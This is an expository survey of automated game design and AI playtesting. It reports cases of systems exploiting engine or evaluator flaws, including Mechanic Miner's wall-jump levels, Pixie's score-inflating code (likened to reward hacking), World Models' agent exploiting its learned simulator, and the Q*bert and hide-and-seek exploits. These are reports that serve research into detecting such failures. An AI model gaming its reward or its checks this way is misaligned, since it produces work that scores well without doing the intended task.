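A program that judges new rules or levels by automated play judges them as the engine runs them. If the engine does something its authors never meant it to do, that behaviour affects the score along with everything else. The argument that this will lead to faulty designs has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The designing system gets its score by running its designs in the engine.
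2. The engine departs in some places from the rules its authors meant it to carry out.
3. The system tries enough designs to reach some of those places.
4. Nothing in the score marks a design that uses them as unwanted.
5. Therefore, some high-scoring designs will work only because of a flaw.

Many level generators don't run the engine. PCGRL's maze reward comes from measurements of the map, so a fault in the collision code can't affect it. Gisslén and colleagues' track generator does rely on the engine, because its reward depends on a solver that runs and jumps in the game. Nasir and colleagues point out that a mechanic's usefulness depends on what it does to play, so systems that invent rules can hardly avoid running the game.

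Engines have flaws, such as the many known glitches in the Super Mario games. Cook (2015) notes in *Co-operative Coevolution for Computational Creativity* that professional testing often misses glitches that need pixel-perfect movement, and that speedrunners, who compete to finish a game as fast as possible, find them later.

The more designs a search tries, the more likely it is to find one that exploits a flaw. Suppose one design in a thousand scores well because of a flaw, and a system tests 1,500 designs at random. The chance that it tests at least one of these is 1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰⁰, or about 78%. Evolutionary algorithms don't sample at random, but they copy designs that score well, so a single design that exploits a flaw can soon have many descendants.

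### Inventing a mechanic by changing a variable

Mechanic Miner (2013), by Michael Cook, Simon Colton, Azalea Raad and Jeremy Gow, met all four conditions. It was part of ANGELINA, Cook's project to build a program that designs games. Mechanic Miner used evolution, not reinforcement learning.

The system started with a working platform game in which Santa runs and jumps to a present. It listed the variables it could reach in the game and its engine using reflection, a programming feature that lets a running program inspect and change its own variables. It then picked one, such as the player's horizontal position, and an operation it could reverse, such as adding 70, doubling, or switching the sign. This gave the player a new button that applied the operation when first pressed and reversed it when pressed again.

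To test a new button, Mechanic Miner used a level that nobody could finish by running and jumping alone. A solver held down each combination of buttons in turn, saving the state of the game several times a second. It then returned to each saved state and tried every combination from there. To keep the search manageable, it dropped states that differed only slightly from earlier ones on the same path, with a tolerance of four pixels, or half a tile. A mechanic scored 1 if the solver finished the level by reaching the present, and otherwise scored the fraction of the level it made accessible.

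Cook chose this test to avoid quantifying fun. It checks whether a mechanic lets the player do something that was impossible before. *A Vision For Continuous Automated Game Design* (2017) later described this measure, accessibility, as good but "quite specific", because it leads to a certain kind of mechanic.

Once it had a mechanic, Mechanic Miner evolved levels to go with it, building each one from between 2 and 20 lines and boxes. A level scored zero if the solver could finish it without the mechanic, or couldn't finish it at all. The remaining levels were scored on the length of the route, the number of times the solver used the mechanic, and the total number of actions. For each measure, the system calculated

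score = max(0, 1 − |target − actual| / target)

and then averaged the three. With a target of four uses of the mechanic, for example, a solution that used it three times scored 0.75 on that measure. If the solver found several solutions with the same number of actions, the level received the lowest of their scores.

The simulator also checked for errors that would crash the game, so the system could reject some faulty designs. But it had no way to reject a design whose fault left the game running and helped the player reach the exit.

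### How the wall jump worked

One of the mechanics moved the player 70 pixels sideways, and then 70 pixels back at the next press. Cook thought it looked rather simplistic. But when Mechanic Miner designed levels for it, some had the exit at the top of a high cliff, which a sideways move shouldn't have helped anyone climb. The solver had recorded its button presses, and Cook used them to work out what had happened:

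1. The player stands near the cliff and presses the new button. The mechanic doesn't check what is at the destination, so the player ends up inside solid wall.
2. The player presses jump. The game's code checks only whether the player is touching a floor, and the collision system counts the wall tile under the player's feet as one.
3. The player rises inside the wall and can jump again from a higher tile.
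4. After enough jumps, the player comes out at the top of the cliff and walks to the exit.

The fault is much like the one in the invented gate level, where a runner who sinks slightly into the gate can jump off it. Cook, who had written the jump code, explained in a forum discussion, *An AI builds a game*, that the code only checked for contact with the ground. He added that the system had used the exploit and "designed levels based on it".

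Mechanic Miner's solver exploited the faulty check, and its level designer then produced cliff levels that could be finished only that way. The system gave a score of zero to levels that its solver couldn't finish, so the cliff levels would have scored zero if Cook had changed the code to refuse a jump from inside a wall.

The case shows that such designs can occur, but not how common they are. Cook describes one flaw in one small game and doesn't say how many levels used it. The solver could also miss flaws. It took between two and eight snapshots a second, so it couldn't find a trick that needed a button press on an exact frame. A more precise solver would find more legitimate solutions, but probably more exploits too.

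### From evolution to reinforcement learning

The argument also applies to reinforcement learning because none of its premises depends on how the system generates designs. An evolutionary algorithm copies a cliff level because the level scores well, and a reinforcement learning designer rewarded with the same score would become more likely to repeat the edits that produced the cliff. It might then build cliffs from new starting maps, because training changes the policy that makes the levels.

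It is less certain how easily a learning designer would find the flaw. A designer that had already learned to earn steady rewards from ordinary levels might seldom try adding a cliff. But if the solver also learned by reinforcement, it could discover exploits by itself, as agents trained only to play often do.

In Mechanic Maker 2.0, a search program wrote the rules and a reinforcement learning agent judged them, so it is only a partial example of a reinforcement learning designer building on a flaw. One rule gave the player a speed boost that carried them through a wall. This looks like a collision flaw, because a solid wall should presumably stop a fast player as well as a slow one.

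### What players made of teleporting

In a pilot study of Mechanic Miner, players disliked a teleport mechanic and could not describe it. This was a different teleport from the 70-pixel one, so the study doesn't test the wall jump directly, but it does show that a solver can make good use of a mechanic that people find baffling. The solver tries every button in every position, without needing a model of what each button does. A person faced with the cliff would have to guess that jumping works inside a wall, which nothing on the screen suggests.

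Cook released some of the system's other work in December 2012 as *A Puzzling Present*, a free game with 30 levels and three mechanics: a high jump, reversed gravity and bouncing. It had no teleport levels, so its large player survey provides no evidence about the wall jump.

The bounce mechanic also surprised Cook, because it relied on a feature of the Flixel engine that he hadn't known about after more than two years of using it. But Flixel's developers had put the feature there on purpose, so a level that needs bouncing doesn't depend on a flaw. Players rated the bouncing levels 2.03 out of 4 for fun, slightly above 1.96 for the high jump.

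### When the tester is at fault

*Mechanic Miner 2023* (Poldervaart, 2024) rebuilt the idea in Unity, a widely used game engine, and replaced the old solver with part of the Go-Explore algorithm. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the states it has reached, returns to one of them and explores from there. Poldervaart ran the system 40 times on each of six levels that were impossible without a new mechanic. Each run took about 8 to 15 minutes on an ordinary desktop computer.

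In one level, a ravine separated the player from the exit. A common solution let the outer walls move, so that the top fell in and formed a bridge. Poldervaart played the level by hand and found it impossible to get across using this mechanic alone. The solver had succeeded because of a mistake in the testing code. When the code returned to an earlier state, it put the player back but left the fallen walls where they were, which allowed combinations of player and wall positions that never occur in real play.

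This mechanic exploited a flaw in the evaluator, not in the game. In one respect it was worse than the wall jump, which at least let a person who knew the trick climb the cliff. A developer can catch this kind of error by replaying the winning button presses from the start of the level without restoring any saved states.

Another mechanic switched off collisions for an obstacle, so that the player could walk into it. When the player switched collisions back on, Unity pushed the two overlapping bodies apart. A player in the upper part of the obstacle was pushed upwards, towards the exit. Unity's developers intended the engine to separate overlapping bodies, but the designer of a platform game may never have meant players to gain height that way. Whether this is a flaw depends on whose rules apply, the engine makers' or the game designer's.

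### Pixie

Mechanic Miner could change only one variable at a time. *Pixie* (Cook, 2025) describes a newer system that writes short pieces of code for existing Unity games. Like Mechanic Miner, Pixie relies on evolution, and it uses no machine learning.

A developer marks the variables and functions that Pixie may use, and the points in the game where its code should run, such as when a ball hits a brick. The developer also writes an objective, such as a high score, and usually a simple automatic player. Pixie then generates two to six lines of code for each point, runs the game and scores the result. It keeps the best candidates, rewrites parts of them and adds new ones. Cook's tests ran for 8 to 10 generations of 15 to 20 candidates.

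Cook first tried Pixie on a version of *Breakout*, in which a ball bounces off a bat and destroys bricks. The automatic player followed the ball perfectly, and the objective was to maximise the score. Pixie often produced code that awarded extra points for each brick. Cook compares this to reward hacking, which means satisfying a reward in an unwanted way, but adds that it could also be seen as similar to a score multiplier. He removed Pixie's access to the scoring functions and ran it again.

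It then produced a ball that grew whenever it hit a brick. Once the ball was large enough, growing made it touch another brick and grow again, until the chain reaction cleared the board. The design did not rely on an engine flaw. It earned a high score while removing most of the gameplay, although Cook thought a person could turn it into something balanced.

The same idea worked differently in a clone of *Arkanoid*, a similar game. In the *Breakout* version, each brick had its own collider, the invisible shape an engine uses to detect contact, while all the bricks in the *Arkanoid* clone shared one. Ordinary play was the same in both, but in the clone, new hits stopped registering once the ball was big enough to touch several bricks at once. Pixie's solution was to make the ball grow only when it hit a wall, which happened less often, so the ball didn't get too big.

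A player would never see the difference between the two colliders, but it changed which design scored best. The flaw's influence is subtler here than in the wall jump, because the *Arkanoid* design avoids the flaw instead of depending on it. The design would still work if someone repaired the collisions, though it might no longer be the best option.

### Limiting what the system may change

Pixie can use only the variables and functions that the developer has labeled. The developer can also set a range for a number's starting value. Removing the labels from the scoring functions stopped the direct score increases, so the method works against some shortcuts.

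Labels are less useful against engine flaws, because they control which variables the system may change, not what happens as a result. The wall jump only required changing the player's horizontal position, which a developer looking for new kinds of movement would probably allow. To exclude the exploit with labels, the developer would have to know that changing this position could put the player inside a wall, where the jump code would malfunction, and a developer who knew that could fix the jump code instead.

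A check on the game's state would be more direct. For example, the solver could reject any route in which the player overlaps a solid tile. That would have ruled out the wall jump even if nobody knew about the faulty jump code. It would also have ruled out some reasonable designs, such as a ghost that can walk through walls.

### Seventeen developers judge the results

Cook showed 17 game developers clips of mechanics made by people and by Pixie, and told them which were which. The developers rated each from 1 to 5. For Pixie's mechanics, they also rated whether a game could use the idea as it was, and whether they could think of a way to improve it.

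| Pixie's mechanic | Surprising | Successful | Clear | Usable now | Improvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout*: ball grows | 3.94 | 4.29 | 4.71 | 2.12 | 4.35 |
| *Breakout*: ball reflects twice | 3.88 | 4.18 | 3.18 | 2.71 | 3.71 |
| *Dodgeball*: balls grow | 2.82 | 4.65 | 4.76 | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| *Dodgeball*: balls create more balls | 2.35 | 4.71 | 4.12 | 3.41 | 3.59 |

The developers found Pixie's mechanics for *Breakout* significantly more surprising than the two made by people, which scored 1.71 and 2.65. They also found Pixie's *Breakout* mechanics much less usable than its mechanics for *Dodgeball*, a game about avoiding bouncing balls. The growing ball was the most surprising and least usable of the four, but it was also the one developers were most confident they could improve.

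The second *Breakout* mechanic reverses the ball's vertical direction twice, so the ball keeps going through the bricks. This closely resembles a common power-up. A human-made version of that power-up scored 1.71 for surprise and 4.82 for clarity, while Pixie's version scored 3.88 for surprise and 3.18 for clarity. Pixie's version may have looked like a fault, or knowing that a program had made it may have affected the ratings.

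The developers watched clips without playing the games or using Pixie, and Cook chose the mechanics from several runs. The ratings are therefore stronger evidence about the appeal of some of Pixie's better ideas than about its usual output. They also don't measure how players would react to a mechanic that relied on an engine flaw, because none of the four mechanics clearly did.

### Bodies that suit the simulator

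The same problem arises when a program designs bodies for simulated creatures. Karl Sims, who evolved creatures that swam and walked, warned in *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994) that evolution would exploit any bug that leaked energy, and even rounding errors. A body that moves on leaked energy depends on an engine flaw, as the cliff levels do, and would stop moving in a simulator that conserved energy.

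David Ha's *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design* (2018) describes a similar task, in which a reinforcement learning agent adjusted the dimensions of its own body while it learned to walk. When Ha placed no limits on the design, the agent produced a very tall walker that fell over and landed at the exit. This shortcut doesn't need an engine flaw, since a tall object really does cover some distance when it falls. It worked because the reward was for reaching the exit and didn't require walking there.

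### Learned simulators

When a neural network simulates the game, errors come from imperfect training rather than faulty rules, but an agent can exploit them in the same way.

In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned simulation of a *Doom* level where monsters throw fireballs. The agent found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from shooting. In the most predictable version of the simulation, it survived for an average of 2,086 time steps, but in the real game it lasted 193, slightly less than an agent that moved at random. Ha and Schmidhuber then made the simulation more random so that the agent couldn't rely on the simulation's errors. At the best setting, the agent survived for 918 steps in the simulation and 1,092 in the real game.

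*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives this problem a precise definition. Let J be the expected return of a policy. A simulator is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J(π) > J(π′) in the real environment, but J(π′) > J(π) in the simulator.

The definition also fits a flawed engine if the intended rules take the place of the real environment. In the gate level, one policy fetches the key and another goes straight to the gate and jumps:

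| Policy | Return under the intended rules | Return in the flawed engine |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the key | 20 | 20 |
| Jump off the gate | −500 | 70 |

Under the intended rules, the jumping policy gets stuck at the gate until the 500 steps run out. The two policies rank in the opposite order in the engine, so an agent trained there will prefer the wrong one.

The paper proves that exploitation is possible in nearly every case if the agent can choose from all policies, including those that change over time. The only exceptions are when the two environments rank all policies identically, or when all policies do equally well in one of them. This gives the argument about engine flaws limited support, because the theorem shows only that a wrongly ranked pair of policies exists, and an agent may never come across it. The theorem also concerns players, so applying it to designers, whose score depends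 on what a solver finds, requires a further step.

Researchers who train robots in learned simulators have run into this problem. *WoVR* (2026) explains that prediction errors build up over a long simulated run and the policy can exploit them. *HaWMPO* (2026) scores how unreliable each part of a simulated run appears to be and penalises the worst parts during training. If such a penalty works, the score does mark flawed behaviour as unwanted, and the argument no longer holds.

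A game developer could try something similar by training an agent to look for engine flaws before a designer can use them. *PROWL* (2026) rewards an agent for finding situations that a learned simulator predicts badly, so that the simulator can learn from them. But with only weak limits on its behaviour, the agent swung the camera wildly, which produced large prediction errors but did little to improve the simulator. Keeping the agent closer to an existing policy prevented this.

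### Hard cases and adopted flaws

A simple test for whether a design depends on a flaw is to repair the flaw and run the solver again:

| Design | Effect of the repair |
|---|---|
| Cliff levels for the teleport | Nobody can finish them |
| Falling walls in *Mechanic Miner 2023* | The solver stops succeeding, as players already do |
| *Arkanoid* ball that grows at the walls | The design still works |
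| Tall walker that falls to the exit | There is no flaw to repair |

The test works only if someone knows about the flaw and people agree that it is one. Developers sometimes change their minds about whether something is a flaw. According to *Minecraft's Top 10 Bugs*, the Creeper, the game's best-known monster, began as a pig whose creator mixed up some coordinates. He kept the result because it looked so unsettling.

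Flaws in a game's rules can become features too. In *Mega Man 4*, a helper robot gives the player a random item. TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki, reports that players could refuse the item, leave the screen and come back for a different one, because the robot kept returning until they took an item. It also reports that the next two games kept this behaviour. Even if the code was the same, a level that required the trick would have depended on a flaw in *Mega Man 4* but on an accepted rule in the later games.

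Level designers make similar decisions. Fans of the puzzle game *Chip's Challenge* call a level "busted" if players can solve it in a way its designer didn't plan. The Bit Busters Club wiki page *Busted level* notes that designers sometimes leave such a solution in because they find it more appealing or instructive. It then counts as an intended solution.

An automated system can't determine by running the game whether the designer accepts a trick that relies on an engine flaw. The engine behaves the same either way, so someone has to tell the system.

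### Is the surprise worth the trouble?

Cook considers the wall jump possibly the most surprising result in his thesis. Surprise matters a great deal in his field, computational creativity, which studies software whose behaviour people would consider creative. He told Heaven, in *An AI that cannibalizes code to create its own video games*, that the discovery showed why he wanted a system independent of him. He also told Smith, in *AI computer program develops free downloadable game for Christmas*, that human players exploit bugs in the same way.

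Climbing by teleporting into walls could make an entertaining puzzle game, and Cook might never have thought of it. That is a good reason to let a system explore flaws while someone is looking for ideas. Cook describes Pixie's real product as ideas, so its output doesn't need to be ready for players. Cook also says the tool is interesting partly because it is messy and needs a person to work with it.

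Relying on the flaw causes problems mainly in finished games. If a developer ships the cliff levels and later corrects the jump code, all of those levels become impossible. If the developer leaves the code alone, players need some way to learn that they can jump inside walls, and the same trick may let them skip parts of other levels. A developer who likes the wall jump can avoid both problems by making it an official rule, with a clear signal on the screen and a level that teaches it. The developer could then replay the solver's recorded button presses after each change to the engine to check that the levels still work.

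That approach needs a person to notice the flaw before the levels reach players. Cook noticed the wall jump because a sideways move couldn't explain how the player climbed. If the flaw had only made the player's jumps slightly longer, the levels might have looked ordinary. A generator that makes new levels during play gives the developer even less chance to notice, because the player is the first person to see each level.

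## Learned agents as testers of games

Developers want to find flaws like the one behind Cook's wall jump before a level generator builds on them or a player posts a video of them. Learning agents can help because they try many things that no person would think of. In some of the best-known examples, researchers trained an agent to win and it found a flaw by accident.

### Exploits found by accident

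In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained neural networks to play eight Atari games. They used an evolution strategy, which makes hundreds of randomly altered copies of a network and combines the best ones. In Q\*bert, a game about hopping between platforms, one network finished the first level and then hopped around, seemingly at random. The game should have moved on to the next level, but instead the platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million. The researchers call this a bug and say they don't know what causes it.

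The network triggered the bug in only 8 of 30 games with slightly different starts. A developer who watched it play three times would have had about a 39% chance of seeing nothing unusual.

In another Q\*bert solution, the agent stopped trying to complete the level. It waited for an enemy to come close and jumped off the edge, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but the scoring rule gave enough points for killing the enemy to earn an extra one, so the agent could keep repeating the trick without relying on a bug.

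Researchers at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*). At each step, the hiders gained 1 point if they were all out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker saw any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward. Agents could move boxes and ramps or lock them in place, but received no reward for using them.

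After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. The seekers later learned to use ramps to climb in, and the hiders responded by locking the ramps at the edge of the play area. The researchers expected this to be the last development. But after 380 million episodes, the seekers were using a locked ramp to climb onto a box and riding the box to the shelter. This worked because an agent could move itself even when it wasn't touching the ground, and any box it was holding moved with it. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes first.

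Baker and colleagues also mention hiders that fled the play area behind boxes and agents that exploited inaccuracies in the physics. Box surfing was easy to miss in the statistics, where it appeared as a slight increase in box movement. It could also be hard to see in the final agents, because the hiders had learned to prevent it. A developer using such agents to look for flaws would therefore need to examine play from throughout training.

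### Rewarding agents for going somewhere new

A playtesting agent is an automated player that people use to learn about a game, such as where its faults are. In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues at Electronic Arts (EA) trained such agents in small 3D test levels where they had deliberately placed faults. The agents earned reward for moving towards a goal and lost it for moving away.

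In one level, a wall didn't block the player. A scripted tester never found this flaw because it followed a navigation mesh, a map of the routes that characters are supposed to take. The learning agent didn't have that map and soon learned to walk through the wall. Another level had five places where a player would get stuck. Bergdahl and colleagues plotted where the agents ran out of time, and all five were obvious from the plot.

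Early in training, the agents explored the level with the faulty wall evenly. By the end, they took a nearly optimal path to the goals and ignored most of the map. Training an agent to reach a goal therefore makes it worse at covering the level, which matters if the faults are away from that path.

A novelty reward, also called a curiosity reward, counteracts this. In a simple version, the program divides the level into cells and counts the agent's visits to each. The reward for the nth visit to a cell might be 1/√n, so the first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. In the gate level, visiting the ground in front of the gate would soon earn very little, while reaching the top of the gate for the first time would still earn 1. An agent could then learn the mid-air jump even without a flag. Camilo Gordillo and colleagues at EA used count-based rewards in 2021 to train many agents to search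 a 3D level for oversights.

Someone still has to decide what counts as new. If the program counts only positions, an agent that has fetched the key gets little reward for carrying it back to the gate, because the agent has been there before. Counting more details can also cause problems. When Baker and colleagues used count-based rewards in their hide-and-seek world and counted only the boxes' positions, the agent moved around and pushed the boxes a lot. Movement fell substantially when they added rotation and speed, or counted everything the agents could observe, probably because small changes in speed or angle then counted as new and the agent had less need to move around.

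*CA2* (2026) points out that visiting every place doesn't guarantee running all of the game's code either. A runner could stand on every tile of the gate level without dying while holding the key, and so miss any bug in the code for that case. The agent in *CA2* therefore also learns from the call stack, the list of functions the game is running at that moment.

Exploration also requires skill, since an agent that keeps losing to the first enemy will never reach the rest of the game. Wuji, a system that Zheng and colleagues tested on online combat games in 2019, therefore trained agents both to make progress and to explore. It combined reinforcement learning with an evolutionary algorithm that handles several goals at once. Such an algorithm could keep both an agent that wins 90% of its fights and reaches a fifth of the game and one that wins 40% and reaches three fifths, because neither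 is better on both counts. The potential saving is large, since one of the games in the Wuji study had employed 30 human testers, according to *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games* (Tufano, Aghajani and colleagues, 2022).

### Reaching a fault without recognising it

An agent with a novelty reward might climb onto the gate, collect its reward and move on. The log would show a visit to a new cell, and nobody would learn that the collision code was broken. Software testers use the term *test oracle* for whatever decides whether a program behaved correctly. Crashes are easy to detect automatically, but a program can only detect that a runner is in the wrong place if it has some description of the right places.

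In *Automated Video Game Testing Using Synthetic and Human-Like Agents* (Ariyurek, Betin-Can and Surer, 2019), the developer supplied this description as a graph of the intended story, such as getting the key and then opening the door, and a list of constraints, such as the rule that the player must never overlap a wall. After each move, the oracle checked the game against both.

The researchers made three small grid games with four levels each and planted 45 bugs in the games' rules. Fifteen people tested the games, producing 427 recordings of play. The researchers then compared these people with two types of agent:

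- *Synthetic agents* followed every route through the story graph, with one extra action inserted each time, such as attacking the key or walking into a wall.
- *Human-like agents* learned their goals from the recordings. The method, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for rewards that would explain what a person did. Each agent learned from a tester's play on three levels and then tested the fourth.

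An agent rewarded for walking into a wall could repeat the attempt forever, because nothing in the game changes when the wall blocks it. The researchers therefore gave their agents a separate record of what they had already tried and limited how often each attempt could earn a reward.

As a group, the human testers found all the bugs in the second game and 90% in each of the others. In the smallest game, the best human-like and synthetic agents found every bug. In the second, the best human-like agents found a share of the bugs about 10 percentage points lower than the human testers did, and the gap was wider in the largest game. An agent that followed only the intended routes found just over 40% of the bugs in the second game, so actions beyond those routes helped find bugs. Most human testers individually found fewer bugs than the synthetic agent, but they did well as a group because they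 tried different things.

These results are better evidence about reaching faults than about recognising them. The oracle was given the intended rules, and the researchers created the bugs by changing how the games implemented those rules. They didn't test the underlying engine, and the oracle didn't check for visual faults. It would also have accepted the beetle bounce in the gate level unless someone had added a rule against it.

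### Looking for slow frames

Performance is easier to judge because it can be measured with a clock. Tufano and colleagues trained agents to find places where a game renders frames slowly. At each step, their system, RELINE, gives the agent the sum of a reward for playing well and a reward for finding a slow spot. Without the reward for playing well, the agent might never get beyond the start of the game.

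They first tried RELINE on two simple games with simulated faults. When the agent entered certain areas for the first time in an episode, the program treated this as a slowdown and gave the agent a reward of 50. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, RELINE's agents visited all four areas in an average of 879 out of 1,000 episodes. Agents trained only to play did so in 25, and a random player in 1. Because RELINE rewarded its agents for entering these areas, this shows only that an agent can learn to look for slow spots while still playing the game.

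The test on *SuperTuxKart*, a 3D racing game, used real drawing times. The agent earned up to 10 points per step for driving forward, and another 10 whenever the next four frames took more than 18.36 milliseconds to draw. It lost a point if it strayed too far from the track. Over 1,000 episodes, RELINE found 173 slow points, compared with 33 for an agent trained only to race. A random driver found 90, but all were near the starting line because it never got further.

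The timings were fairly reliable, because when Tufano and colleagues repeated the same drive 300 times, the slow parts were in much the same places. But 18.36 milliseconds for four frames is about 218 frames per second, more than players need. The researchers used powerful hardware and the lowest graphics settings, so the results identify places that might be slow on an ordinary computer. Training RELINE took about 30 hours, ten times as long as training the ordinary racing agent.

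### Reinforcement learning in large productions

Test levels and open-source games are much easier to work with than a commercial game in mid-development. Gillberg, Bergdahl and colleagues describe in *Technical Challenges of Deploying Reinforcement Learning Agents for Game Testing* (2023) how EA added learning agents to its existing test system for *Battlefield 2042* and the 2023 remake of *Dead Space*. An earlier game, *Battlefield V*, had shown the need for automation. It had 601 features to test, which they estimate would take about half a million hours, or 300 years of work, by hand.

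EA already had scripted testers that could walk, fight and follow objectives. These testers had trouble with helicopters, which even expert players found hard to fly during development, and whose handling kept changing. In *Dead Space*, the difficulty was moving in zero gravity. The team trained agents only for these kinds of movement and left everything else to the scripts. A script could walk the tester to a helicopter, and the trained network would take over when it got in.

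The agents earned reward for staying close to a line between waypoints, facing the next waypoint, getting nearer to it and reaching it, but not for finding bugs. Agents piloting helicopters lost reward for flying sideways or upside down. Once trained, the agents could run the existing tests in places the scripts had struggled to reach.

Most of the difficulties were practical:

- *Speed.* *Battlefield 2042* is a multiplayer game, so the team could train 250 agents at once on five servers. *Dead Space* has a single player, and they managed only seven.
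- *A changing game.* The developers kept changing the game, and a trained agent would almost certainly need retraining. Gillberg and colleagues recommend starting from a stable copy and accepting updates only once training works.
- *Faults caused by testing.* When the team ran the game faster than normal to save time, parked helicopters fell through the ground. A player would never encounter this fault, so a tester that reported it would waste the developers' time.

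Gillberg and colleagues conclude that using reinforcement learning to test games is possible but difficult. They don't report how many bugs the agents found, or compare the cost with hiring more testers. They also note that when an agent gets stuck because of a bug, the bug is hard to fix without some explanation of the agent's behaviour. An agent might also get stuck simply because it plays poorly.

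### RAID: ten ways to score

Sports games have a different problem, which is that players may discover a move that nearly always beats the computer-controlled goalie. They can then keep scoring with it, even though every rule works as written. Testers of EA's ice hockey games search for such moves by hand, and have to search again after changes to the goalie.

An agent trained to score usually finds the same strong move every time. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues, 2026) describes RAID, a method that EA researchers used to find several different moves in a development version of *NHL 26*.

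The agent controls one forward, who starts near the centre line and faces only the goalie. It has the same controls as a human player: two control sticks for skating and moving the hockey stick, and five buttons for feints that draw the goalie out of position. It can act only once every five frames, and the program smooths its stick movements so it can't rely on superhuman reactions. It observes the position, speed and direction of the puck, net and goalie, along with its own last eight actions.

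The agent gets its main reward for scoring a goal. To help it learn, it also gets smaller rewards for moving the puck closer to the net and for taking shots that the game's own formula rates as promising. The researchers chose Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm that encourages varied actions during training. The *Battlefield* team had found it less stable than PPO, but it learns from less play, which is useful when the game runs slowly.

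RAID repeats four steps:

1. Train a new agent until it scores on 90% of its attempts or hasn't improved for 50,000 steps.
2. Let it play until it has scored 100 goals, and record the average position of the shots and the most common type of shot. This pair is the agent's strategy.
3. Add the strategy to a list, unless the agent scores on fewer than 10% of its attempts.
4. Start again with a new agent that gets no reward for strategies similar to any on the list.

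Two strategies are similar if they use the same type of shot from positions within 2 metres of each other. A new strategy z therefore earns reward only if, for every earlier strategy z′,

type(z) ≠ type(z′) or distance(z, z′) > 2 m

Suppose the first agent learned a backhand shot from 4 metres in front of the net. The next agent gets no reward for a backhand from 5 metres straight in front, but it can earn the full reward for a backhand from 7 metres, or for a wrist shot from the original spot. The development team suggested the 2-metre rule, and a tester can change it without knowing reinforcement learning.

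For comparison, Fuchs and colleagues trained 20 agents in the ordinary way, each with a different random start. The agents found only two strategies, a snapshot from the left (nine agents) and a backhand from the right (eleven). RAID found ten strategies in its first ten rounds, and did so again in a repeat of the experiment, where the ten rounds took 14 hours on one computer. The approaches to the net also varied, although the rule is based only on the shot. For example, two agents that shot from almost the same spot skated in from opposite sides because one used a backhand and the other a snapshot.

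The researchers first used RAID on an outdated version of the game. When they showed the results to the development team, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers already knew about and that were still unfixed in that version. This is good evidence that RAID finds the kind of move testers care about. The paper doesn't give the number of exploits the testers knew about, so the share RAID would find is unknown. It also doesn't report any exploit that was new to them.

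### Goals without a shot

Some of RAID's agents scored without shooting, which the researchers hadn't expected. Their program recorded a strategy only when the agent took a shot, so these goals never reached the list, and later agents could have kept earning rewards for them. The researchers fixed this by using the puck's last position before the goal when there was no shot. They take the episode as further evidence that exploits are hard to define before someone has seen them.

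Using averages leaves a similar gap. One agent shot from either of two places, depending on where it started, and about a third of its shots were more than 2 metres from the average. Later agents could still earn rewards for those shots. In an extreme case, an agent might take half its shots from 3 metres left of centre and half from 3 metres right. The average would be in the centre, so RAID would rule out a spot the agent never used and keep rewarding shots from the other two.

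RAID also finds new strategies less often the longer it runs. The 30-round experiment took 48 hours, and 11 of the rounds ended with agents that scored too rarely to count. Only three of the last 11 rounds added any strategies to the list.

A person still has to review the list, because a reliable way to score may be an exploit or a good shot that the designers presumably want to work. Testers can add moves they approve of to the list before the first round, so that RAID doesn't spend time finding them, but only if they already know about those moves.

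RAID can't confirm that a repair worked either. The two experiments produced mostly similar strategies, but each produced some that the other didn't. If an exploit is missing from a run after the repair, the repair may have worked or the agents may just have found other moves. Replaying the old agent doesn't show whether the repair worked, because a slight change in the goalie's behaviour can make the agent fail even though a person can still use the exploit. Fuchs and colleagues say that testers still have to try the move themselves.

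### Testers built on language and vision models

Language models already contain information about how games usually work, so they can sometimes detect a fault that no developer has described. NetEase's TITAN, which tests online role-playing games, uses a language model both to play and as the oracle that judges whether the game is behaving correctly. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025) reports that TITAN completed 95% of its tasks and that eight real testing operations use it. *GBQA* (Jiang, Chen and Chen, April 2026) tested language models on 30 games with a total of 124 verified bugs, and the best model found 48.39% of them.

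Pictures can be harder to judge. In *How Far Can VLMs Go for Visual Bug Detection?*, Lu, Senchenko and colleagues (2026) gave 19,738 frames from 41 hours of gameplay video to a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. Half of the bug reports it produced with a single prompt were wrong. Even a low rate of false alarms can be a problem when faults are rare. Luo and colleagues cite a program that detected faulty textures with 86.8% accuracy and wrongly flagged 6.7% of good images. If one frame in a thousand had a fault, that program would raise about 67 false alarms for every real fault.

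Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multimodal Agents for Auditing 3D Worlds*, measured separately whether a tester reaches a fault and whether it recognises it. They split the probability of finding a fault into three parts:

P(found) = P(in view) × P(triggered, if in view) × P(recognised, if triggered)

To discover that a lantern changes colour when nobody is looking, for example, the tester has to see the lantern, look away and back, and notice the change. The researchers tested several systems on 213 tasks, each with one hidden fault. One system was a small model that they had trained on successful searches by the much larger Gemini 4 Argon. In another, six copies of the small model explored separately and Argon reviewed their recordings.

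| Tester | In view | Triggered | Recognised, of those triggered | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small model | 72.3% | 65.7% | 19.0% | 15.7% | $0.03 |
| Gemini 4 Argon alone | 88.7% | 85.0% | 61.3% | 54.9% | $3.22 |
| Six small models, reviewed by Argon | 91.1% | 88.3% | 58.0% | 55.9% | $0.69 |

The small model triggered about two thirds of the faults but recognised fewer than one in five of those. With more explorers and a better reviewer, the system matched Argon alone at about a fifth of the cost. Faults involving changes over time remained difficult to detect. The six explorers reached 87.5% of them, but the system detected only 22.5%.

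These rates may overstate how well the testers would do in a real game. The testers received a hint about the type of fault, and a task counted as solved if any of their findings was right, so false alarms didn't lower the score. Yang and colleagues suggest that a tester like this could reward agents that build 3D worlds. At present, such an agent would seldom lose reward for an object that changed while out of view.

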